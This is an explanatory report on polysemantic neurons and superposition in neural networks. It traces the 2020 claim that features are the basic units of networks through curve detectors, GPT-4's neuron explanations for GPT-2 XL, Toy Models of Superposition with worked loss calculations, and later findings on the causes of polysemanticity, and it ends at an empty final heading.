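# Polysemanticity and the revision of features as the fundamental units of neural networks

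## The 2020 claim about features, and the neurons that did not fit it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights, which a training process sets from examples. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network follows, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this, by examining the numbers inside a network while it runs. The field needs a unit of description, and the single neuron is an obvious candidate. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Much of the field's theory since 2020 has come from attempts to work out what the unit is, if it isn't the neuron.

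### Activations as points in a space

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation vector for that input. A neuron is one entry in this list.

In an invented layer with only two neurons, photographs of cats produce the activation vector (4, 3) and photographs of cars produce (3, 4). On a graph with one axis for each neuron, the two kinds of photograph are two points. Both neurons are active for both kinds, so neither activation alone is a good label for cats or for cars. A weighted sum of the activations works better. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, cats give 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4, and cars give 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. A fixed set of weights like this is a direction, which on the graph is a line through the origin, and the weighted sum is the projection of the activation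 vector onto that direction. (The squares of the weights should sum to one, as they do here.) The weights (−0.6, 0.8) pick out cars in the same way, giving 0 for cats and 1.4 for cars. A single neuron is also a direction, with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1).

There is a reason to expect individual neurons to have meanings of their own. After combining its inputs, a layer usually applies a simple function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because the function acts along the axes, the axes differ from all other directions. This reason does not apply to the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to in a transformer, the design behind current language models. No such function acts on the residual stream's coordinates one at a time, so there is no obvious reason for a single coordinate to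 have its own meaning, and researchers describe the stream's contents in terms of directions.

Two more terms help describe real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of neurons. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a few chosen directions. It can be a line, a plane, or a flat region of more dimensions, and it always passes through the origin. Principal components are directions ordered by how much the activation vectors vary along them. The first is the direction of greatest variation, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. In the two-neuron layer, all the difference between cats and cars runs along the diagonal (0.71, −0.71), so one component describes it completely. This component separates the two concepts only by luck, since the method measures variation, not concepts.

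To find out whether a network uses the information in an activation vector, researchers intervene by changing the vector during a run and checking how the output changes. For example, they could replace a car photograph's activation vector, (3, 4), with (4, 3) from another run and check whether the later layers now classify the photograph as a cat. This is called patching. Steering instead moves the vector some distance along a chosen direction.

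### Claim 1

The current debate over the units of neural networks goes back to three claims that six OpenAI researchers published in March 2020. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claimed first that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. The second claim was that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs that carry out recognisable algorithms. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different models.

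The essay's glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which gives one number for each image or text. A meaningful feature genuinely responds, though perhaps noisily, to a property that a person could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A pure feature responds to one such property, and a polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated ones.

Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative. They borrowed the form from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists kept two of them, but the third, on how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong statement was worth that risk. They meant their claims both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. On the empirical reading, evidence about the insides of networks can refute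 Claim 1. On the normative reading, Claim 1 is advice, which fails if another way of studying networks works better. Either reading could hold without the other. Features might be the most useful thing to look for even in a network with structure that no list of features captures, or a network might divide perfectly into features but have too many for anyone to use.

In 2020, researchers disagreed about the empirical reading. Some thought it almost trivial that meaningful neurons exist. Others held that image networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns that people cannot perceive, and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons had misread them. Olah and colleagues answered these doubts by citing the thousands of hours they had spent studying individual neurons, which had led them to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases some other direction, is understandable. This is a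 claim about frequency, but the essay supports it with worked examples rather than a count.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The examples come from InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The most thorough example concerns ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation. Olah and colleagues chose these curve detectors because they lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or cars, which many people did not.

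"Zoom In" gives seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Four of them (feature visualization, dataset examples, synthetic examples and joint tuning) concern the images that make the neurons fire. The other three (feature implementation, feature use and handwritten circuits) concern the weights.

Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. For these neurons the result is reliably a curve. Olah and colleagues took this to establish a causal link, since whatever is in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more. Photographs that excite a neuron are weaker evidence of causation. Many of those that most strongly excite one of the ten, unit 379 (written 3b:379), show clocks, and someone who had only the photographs might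 conclude that it detects clocks. Joint tuning tests the ten neurons as a family. The researchers rotated photographs that excite one detector, and as that detector gradually stopped firing, the one for the next orientation started.

The arguments from weights instead concern how the neuron comes to fire. A 5 × 5 grid of weights links each curve detector to each simpler curve detector in the layer before. When the two detectors respond to similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for a short tangent piece at each point of the arc. When the orientations are opposed, the weights are negative. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building curve detectors with weights set by hand. Over a range of radii and orientations, these artificial neurons respond to synthetic curves approximately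 as the natural ones do. This is strong evidence that the algorithm they describe is sufficient for detecting curves, but weaker evidence that the natural neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues noted many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

"Zoom In" acknowledges that its seven arguments do not fully rule out the possibility that a curve detector fires, in rare cases, for a different kind of stimulus. It argues that any such stimulus would have to be rare or cause only weak activation.

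Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) looked for that secondary case in a companion article, *Curve Detectors*. They sampled images across the whole range of activations of 3b:379, and one of them sorted more than 800 by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation, and unrelated images. Strong activations went almost entirely with curves, but they are very rare. The neuron fires in only 11 percent of cases, and mostly weakly. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and had some evidence for this. When they traced which earlier neurons had caused the firing, many "unrelated" images turned out to contain faint curves that the labeller had missed. They also chose not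 to draw a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of a detector's errors, because mislabelled weak cases would have dominated it. The purity of even this neuron is therefore well supported for strong activations but rather less certain for weak ones.

Drawn curves gave cleaner tests. The best of them drove the curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. Changing a curve's colour or fill made little difference, but tiny changes in its orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

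This evidence shows that at least one family of neurons corresponds closely to a describable property. It took months of work on ten neurons in mixed3b, a layer close enough to the input for people to trace every step. Neurons in later layers may not correspond as closely to describable properties.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of the later layer mixed4e, or 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article on the same network, had already presented this neuron. Ordinary feature visualization tends to produce a single extreme image, which can hide a second meaning. The 2017 method therefore generated several images together and penalised similarity between them. For 4e:55, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

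Olah and colleagues argued from the optimised images that the neuron responds to several distinct things, rather than to some shape or sheen that cat faces and car fronts share. If it had responded to a common element, the optimisation would have produced that element. Instead, it produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable. They contrasted this neuron with one that detects dog heads in any pose. That neuron also receives input from two separate groups of earlier neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, but both groups respond to dog heads.

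The contrast is convincing for cats and cars, but it depends on a human judgement about which things belong together, and that judgement is harder for some neurons. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which goes through the network layer by layer, describes one neuron that reacts to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which look alike, and another that reacts to turtle shells and fretted instruments. According to the same appendix, neurons that react to several unrelated concepts begin to appear around layer 4d, four layers after the curve detectors, and by 5b the neurons no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas.

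Polysemantic neurons are a bigger problem for Claim 2 than for a catalogue of neurons. A researcher can still list the things that 4e:55 responds to, but reading a circuit is harder. A positive weight from a pure wheel detector to a pure car detector clearly means that wheels are evidence for cars. If each neuron instead has five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections between meanings, because it multiplies the first neuron's activation whatever caused it. Olah and colleagues pointed out that nobody can consider the 25 individually. Some may be part of the computation and others may be accidents that different weights compensate for, but a researcher can't tell which from the weight alone.

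They hoped to "unfold" a network after training, converting it into a larger description in which every polysemantic neuron has become several pure features. They also hoped to train networks that do not develop polysemantic neurons in the first place. Research at the time on learning such "disentangled" representations mostly dealt with features that researchers already knew about, in models that generate images. The essay suggested that polysemantic neurons arise because a network spreads features over many neurons to fit more of them in, an idea it named superposition.

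### Three hundred thousand explanations

A few examples from an image network cannot show how common the problem is. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the largest early attempt to go through a language model neuron by neuron. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model from 2019.

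Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes, describe the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and picked out, for each neuron, the 20 on which it was most active. GPT-4 received these with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and wrote a phrase such as "days of the week". A separate run of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the phrase and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the true activations *a*:

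ρ = cov(*s*, *a*) / (σ*ₛ* σ*ₐ*)

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations and about 0 if they are unrelated. A stricter test replaced the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and measured how far the model's output shifted, but it required too much computation for general use.

OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that over 1,000 neurons, well under one percent of the total, reached 0.8. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply when the researchers applied the method to larger models. Jeff Wu, who helped lead the project, told TechCrunch that many neurons "activate on five or six different things" with no discernible pattern, as relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*.

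The scores do not show that more than 99 percent of the neurons are polysemantic, because several other things also lower a score. GPT-4 may miss a pattern that exists, which Wu said sometimes happened. Its explanations were worse than people's, and scores rose when it could revise them using counterexamples, even though the neurons had not changed. The simulator may misapply a good explanation. The neuron may fire too rarely for a sample of text to test it well. OpenAI listed, alongside polysemanticity, the possibility that a neuron represents a single concept that humans do not understand or have no word for. Such a neuron would seem to respond to unrelated things.

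Suppose a neuron is either on or off and has *k* unrelated meanings, all rare and equally frequent. An explanation that describes one meaning perfectly and omits the rest would then have a correlation of about 1/√*k* with the neuron's activity, which is 0.71 for two meanings and 0.45 for five. Atkinson and Feucht give the average score in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL as 0.147, on a test that favours high scores because it includes texts that activate the neuron strongly. A neuron would need about 46 clean, separate meanings for these alone to bring the average so low. Real neurons are not this simple, but it seems very likely that poor explanations, poor simulation and unintelligible neurons account for a good part of the result.

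A high score is not reliable evidence that a neuron represents a single feature, either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. It checked whether each neuron fired on words that fit its explanation, using generated sentences, and whether the words on which it fired fit the explanation. On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the words that fit its explanation, and only 50 percent of the words on which it fired were covered by the explanation. One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not respond to a mention of Thursday but did respond in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these neurons, higher GPT-4 scores did not go with better performance on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

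They blamed the scoring method, which uses only ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if "2001" occurs in one of the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about half a percent. Otherwise, the wrong explanation can get a perfect score. The test can also miss a second meaning that activates the neuron only weakly, because the explanation and half of the test are based on the strongest activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that most evaluations of neuron explanations still consider only the inputs that activate a neuron most, the kind of input on which the curve detectors also looked purest.

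*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to break a neuron's activity into elementary components, group these into distinct meanings, and explain each group separately. The resulting explanations correlate significantly better with the neurons' activations than explanations from a single pass. One would expect this if many neurons have several describable meanings that do not fit in a single phrase. But the method also revises every explanation repeatedly, and OpenAI had found that revision alone raises scores, so some of the gain may come from revision rather than from separating the meanings.

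The GPT-2 XL data show that almost none of the neurons can be described well by a single short phrase of the kind GPT-4 could write in 2023. This was a problem for anyone who hoped to understand a language model by reading a list of its neurons, whatever the true share of polysemantic ones.

### From neurons to directions

Huang and colleagues also tested whether single neurons affect the model's behaviour. They used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They then reran the prompt with chosen neurons set to the values they take when the year is 2000. If those neurons encode the year, the model should now answer 2001. Neurons they chose using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as neurons they chose at random, except on tasks with numbers. Neurons whose activity on the test texts tracked the concept did far better, but it took hundreds of them together,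 and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way. They concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit of analysis. However, a concept that hundreds of neurons encode jointly is still consistent with Claim 1, as long as it corresponds to some weighted combination of them.

In the 2023 project, Bills and colleagues also looked for directions other than neurons that GPT-4 could explain. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction so that its real activations agreed better with the simulated ones, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons of the same layer. The comparison favors these directions, because the procedure selected them for their scores and the neurons were not selected.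 It still shows that well-explained directions exist in a layer whose neurons are mostly badly explained. The scores only measure how well real and simulated activations correlate, so they cannot establish whether GPT-2 XL uses those directions.

Gorton (2024) later found similar evidence in InceptionV1. The study re-examined the network's early layers, including its curve detectors, using sparse autoencoders, which learn directions from a network's activations. It found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. A neuron may look meaningless, like neurons 1 and 2 in the invented layer of cats and cars, because it helps represent several features, none of which we can identify by inspecting that neuron alone.

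By then the direction had replaced the neuron as the default unit. This was a mild revision, because the 2020 wording already allowed for it. Claim 1 says that features correspond to directions, and a note explains that a direction is a linear combination of neurons in a layer. Olah and colleagues added that they often found it most helpful to talk about individual neurons, but that other combinations are sometimes more useful, especially where neurons are polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* had gone nearly as far in 2017, when it concluded from 4e:55 that neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units and proposed vectors in activation space as the more general notion.

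The same article concluded that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. It summarised two earlier results, one from a group that had found random directions as meaningful as neurons and one from a group that had found neurons interpretable more often. The article's conclusion fits what the activation function would lead one to expect, which is that features tend to align with individual neurons but often don't.

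Defining features as directions reconciled the claim with 4e:55 but made it harder to test. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and people could in principle inspect every one and report how many are meaningful, but the layer has infinitely many directions. A neuron that makes no sense is no longer evidence against the claim, since the meaningful directions may lie elsewhere, and a direction that does make sense is weaker evidence for it than it seems, since random directions often make sense too. The claim now needed a way to find the right directions that did not depend on someone judging by eye what looked like a pattern, and in 2017 there was none. *Feature Visualization* admits that its authors had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and did not know whether any particularly meaningful ones existed.

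## Superposition as the explanation of polysemantic neurons

A neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 detects cars. It responds to windows near the top of the image patch it covers and to wheels near the bottom. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, even though it could have kept a car detector.

This observation ruled out one possible explanation of these polysemantic neurons, that the network could not distinguish cars from dogs. The network already had a pure car neuron, and the following layer mixed that neuron's signal with others. Olah and colleagues used this as their example of superposition. The network can save neurons by using the same ones for cars and dogs, and because few photographs show both, later layers can usually still determine which of the two made them fire.

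One circuit can't show when the benefits of sharing neurons outweigh the drawbacks. Two years later, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this using tiny networks trained on artificial data. The group, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, which Olah had joined, had specified the features in the data, so they could see exactly where a network represented each one.

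### Three definitions of a feature

Before the experiments, *Toy Models* considers three working definitions of a feature. One counts any function of the input as a feature. This is too broad, since "cat" would be no better a feature than "cat plus car", even though the latter looks like a mixture of two more basic things. Another counts only properties humans can understand, which is too narrow. If AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had noticed, that structure should still count.

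Elhage and colleagues preferred the remaining definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they consistently appear in capable vision models. They hoped that a larger network would also dedicate a neuron to each property that researchers have so far seen only in polysemantic neurons. They admitted that the definition is slightly circular and said they weren't very attached to it.

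The 2020 glossary had called a feature meaningful if it responded to something a person could put into words. The new definition removes that requirement, so it can include concepts that humans have no word for. It is also harder to check, because it refers to networks that perhaps nobody has trained. A property with no neuron of its own in a given network could still be a feature, because the network may just be too small.

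### Features added together

*Toy Models* also gave Claim 1 a formula. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with values *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, and each has a direction *W*₁, *W*₂, *W*₃, then the activation vector is

*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …

This is the original form of the linear representation hypothesis, which combines two properties. Decomposability means that the activations can be described in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on one another's values. Linearity means that each feature has a direction. The hypothesis allows any amount of complicated processing between the photograph and the value of "dog". Only the last step, from the features' values to the activation vector, has to be a weighted sum. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on what one takes the features to be.

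The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that linearly represented features are easier for a network to use. A layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron can pick out such a feature in one step, whereas a feature in another format would take several layers to read. They thought networks could use non-linear formats but that these would generally be inefficient. This makes linearity a reasonable default assumption but doesn't prove it.

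The formula does not specify which directions the features take. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if its activation function encourages features to align with its neurons. Word embeddings lack a privileged basis. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix *M*, and the weights that read the embeddings by *M*⁻¹, would change the coordinates but not the network's behavior. With a ReLU between the two steps, the behavior would generally change. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for the coordinates of a privileged basis.

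"Toy Models of Superposition" describes four properties of representations, each stricter than the one before. A representation may be decomposable, linear, free of superposition, and aligned so that its features correspond to individual neurons. The paper defines the third property using a matrix *W* whose columns are the feature directions. The product *W*ᵀ*W* contains the dot product of every pair of directions. A representation is in superposition if this product has no inverse, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions. The paper hypothesizes that the first two properties are widespread and that the last two hold only sometimes.

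Claim 1 still holds under this account, since it depends only on the first two. But the account removes the reason for expecting to find features by looking at neurons one at a time.

A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Features that use almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other. If two features lie along vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.1, a value of 1 for the first feature produces a reading of 0.1 for the second, even when the second is absent.

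### The experiment

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues generated their own. Each input *x* is a list of *n* features. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They thought of *x* as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The small network compresses this list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

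*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The same matrix *W* does the compressing and the rebuilding, so each feature has one unambiguous direction. The bias *b* is a constant that the network adds to each output. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss, which is the squared error on each feature multiplied by that feature's importance *I*ᵢ:

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

A feature's importance represents how much it would help with a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart. "Toy Models of Superposition" also trained a linear version of the model, without the final ReLU, for comparison.

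With five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before, the linear version always represents only the five most important features. The ReLU version does the same when every feature is always present. As the features become rarer, it begins to represent more than five. The less important features are the first to share dimensions, in antipodal pairs, whose directions are exact opposites. When features are very rare, all of them share dimensions.

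A small network with five features to represent in two dimensions stores more of them as they become sparser. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs and drops the fifth. At 90 percent, it stores all five as the points of a pentagon.

The linear version never does this. In a slightly simplified setting, its loss has two parts:

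*L* ~ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

The first part falls as the network represents each feature more fully, and the second grows with the interference between features. Without a ReLU, representing an extra feature never reduces the first part by more than it increases the second. The ReLU changes this balance by turning negative outputs into zero. When only one feature is active, any negative interference it causes in the other features' outputs adds nothing to the second part.

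In the pentagon, each direction makes an angle of 72 degrees with its two neighbours and 144 degrees with the other two. A feature with value 1 therefore produces false readings of about 0.31 for the neighbours and −0.81 for the others. The ReLU sets the −0.81 to zero. A slightly negative bias removes some of the 0.31 but also weakens the true signal, which the longer vectors in the trained networks offset.

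### Two features on one line

The smallest possible case, in which two equally important features must share a single number, shows why rarity matters so much. Elhage and colleagues worked out the losses for this case in a notebook that accompanies the paper, but the arithmetic here is original to this report. Each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and when active its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

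One option is to store the two features as opposites, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, with no bias. The outputs are then ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only one feature is active, its output is exactly right and the other is correctly zero. Errors occur only when both are active, which happens with probability *p*². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.4 give outputs of 0.5 and 0, which are both wrong by 0.4. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average, and the expected loss is *p*²/3.

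The other option is to store one feature perfectly and always output the mean of the other, *p*/2. The loss is then the variance of the missing feature, *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

Sharing a dimension gives a lower loss than leaving out a feature when *p*²/3 is less than *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which is when *p* is below 4/7. At *p* = 0.1, sharing gives a loss of 0.0033, about a ninth of the 0.0308 from leaving a feature out. At *p* = 0.01, the ratio is about a hundredth. Sharing does better for rare features because it causes an error only when both occur together, which almost never happens, whereas leaving a feature out causes an error every time that feature occurs.

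The calculation also shows that the benefit of sharing depends on the ReLU. The best linear readout of either feature from *h* leaves half of that feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Together, these two losses equal the loss from dropping one feature, so a linear network would gain nothing by sharing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), makes the same point with features that are simply on or off. Researchers train linear probes, which are weighted sums, to test whether a layer contains some piece of information. The survey warns that a probe can score badly on a feature that the layer stores and that a non-linear step would recover almost perfectly.

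*Toy Models* trained this two-feature network many times, varying how often the features occurred and how important the second was relative to the first. The second feature was either missing, stored alone, or stored opposite the first, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The paper calls this a phase change. As *p* falls, the loss of one arrangement drops below the loss of another, as it does at 4/7 in the example, and the optimum jumps to the new arrangement. However, the paper's analysis compared only a few natural candidates. According to Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath's exact calculation for the version without a bias, published as a comment on the paper, found another regime. When both features are important and often active, their directions can coincide, with weights of about 0.71 each, and the network cannot distinguish them.

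### Polygons and polyhedra

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the arrangements become more varied. Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator sums the squared projections of every feature, including this one, onto that direction. For three directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart, the ratio is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3.

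As they varied the sparsity, the values did not spread out evenly between 0 and 1. They clustered at particular fractions, which belong to regular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

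Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling charged particles arrange themselves on a sphere. Features that interfere with one another behave similarly. The 30 dimensions divide into small groups at right angles to one another, with one shape in each, so features in different groups do not interfere.

Unequal features distort the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer than the rest, the others moved towards it. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the other four abruptly rearranged into two antipodal pairs.

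They suspected that some of this was "too elegant to be true" of anything but the toy model, and later work supports that suspicion. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), by Scherlis and colleagues, studied a similar model with a quadratic activation function instead of ReLU. Shi and colleagues report that the quadratic model favours one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms small polyhedra. The trade-off between features is more robust than these shapes. In the quadratic model too, the most important features each get a whole dimension and the least important get none. Features in between can share dimensions, provided that their values vary mainly through rare, large departures from the average, as the values of sparse features often do.

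### From storage to computation

This experiment does not yet explain polysemantic neurons, because the compressed layer *h* has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis. Rotating all of its directions together leaves every dot product, and therefore the network's output, unchanged. The experiment shows superposition in *h*, but there is no reason to expect that layer's individual coordinates to be meaningful. Explaining neurons like 4e:55 requires a layer with an activation function, in a network that does more with the features than store them.

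In one such experiment in *Toy Models*, a network has to output the absolute value of each of many rare features. The obvious circuit uses two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. According to Shi and colleagues, networks with too few neurons for this share them between features, and several neurons jointly compute one output. When a shared neuron wrongly excites an output, another can inhibit that output strongly enough to push it below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to zero. These neurons are polysemantic because the network has too few of them, as Olah and colleagues had suspected of the car circuit.

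From results like this, Elhage and colleagues hypothesized more broadly that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron. A layer can store exponentially many rare features, but computing with them is more tightly limited. Shi and colleagues review proofs of this by Adler and Shavit (2024) for networks that must combine features in pairs. If a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to produce any chosen list of pairwise combinations, its width *m* limits that list to roughly *m*² entries, and in fact slightly fewer.

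It is less clear whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the set-up had added a small linear mixture of the inputs to the target. When they removed it, the advantage vanished. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the target without this mixture and found that, under squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100 features, using five to seven neurons for each feature and sharing each neuron among ten to twelve features.

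They tested this account by moving one feature's pattern of activity onto another's neurons, and the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tried. So training can produce polysemantic neurons that compute, though here it did so only under a particular loss. In *Toy Models*, squared error had been enough to make features share storage. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which uses yet another loss, so neither result transfers to them directly.

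### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A shortage of neurons would produce polysemantic ones, but so could other causes, the simplest of which is rotation. When two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and reversing the rotation would give each feature its own neuron again. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity depends on the coordinates used to describe a layer, whereas interference depends only on the feature directions themselves.

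Researchers define superposition differently. Shi and colleagues say features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each of them accurately. In the invented layer where cats give (4, 3) and cars give (3, 4), the two directions overlap heavily, but a suitable pair of weighted sums recovers both features exactly. This is superposition by their definition but not by the one in *Toy Models*, because there are two dimensions for two features and the matrix *W*ᵀ*W* has an inverse. The difference matters in practice because only the *Toy Models* definition implies that the layer has too few dimensions for its features.

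Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied small networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. Because training starts from random weights, one neuron may happen to begin with relatively strong connections to two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both. Noise, or a penalty that limits how many neurons are active, can keep both features on that neuron. They called this incidental polysemanticity and presented it as a second cause that can operate alongside a shortage of neurons.

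Features can easily end up sharing a neuron by chance, even when neurons far outnumber features. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so the number of neurons would have to grow just as fast to keep such collisions rare. Training does not assign features at random, and it favors separating two features that often occur together, because one neuron cannot represent both independently. But this pressure is weak for features that rarely occur together. This complicates the definition that Elhage and colleagues preferred, because a network "sufficiently large" to dedicate a neuron to each feature might need far more neurons than there are features.

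Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic may share a word form. A neuron that fires on both river banks and savings banks may be detecting the word "bank", a single property of the text. Earlier studies found that language models' activations group by word before they group by meaning, so a measure that compares only meanings can misclassify a word detector as a mixture of concepts.

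These causes call for different remedies. Adding neurons should relieve a shortage of them, changing coordinates should undo a rotation, and starting training differently might prevent a chance collision. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some evidence suggests that the contributions vary between layers of the same model. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which the early layers of language models tended to hold many features in superposition, while the middle layers included neurons dedicated to high-level features.

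Indirect evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. If many features share a dimension, an attacker can change many of them slightly so that their small false signals add up on one target. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability to such changes more than triples in the toy model as superposition forms. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) widened the compressed layer of a small artificial classifier until each class had its own dimension, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This is good evidence that shared directions can cause the vulnerability, but weaker evidence that they do so in large networks, where researchers can only measure the overlap indirectly.

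### What the toy model takes for granted

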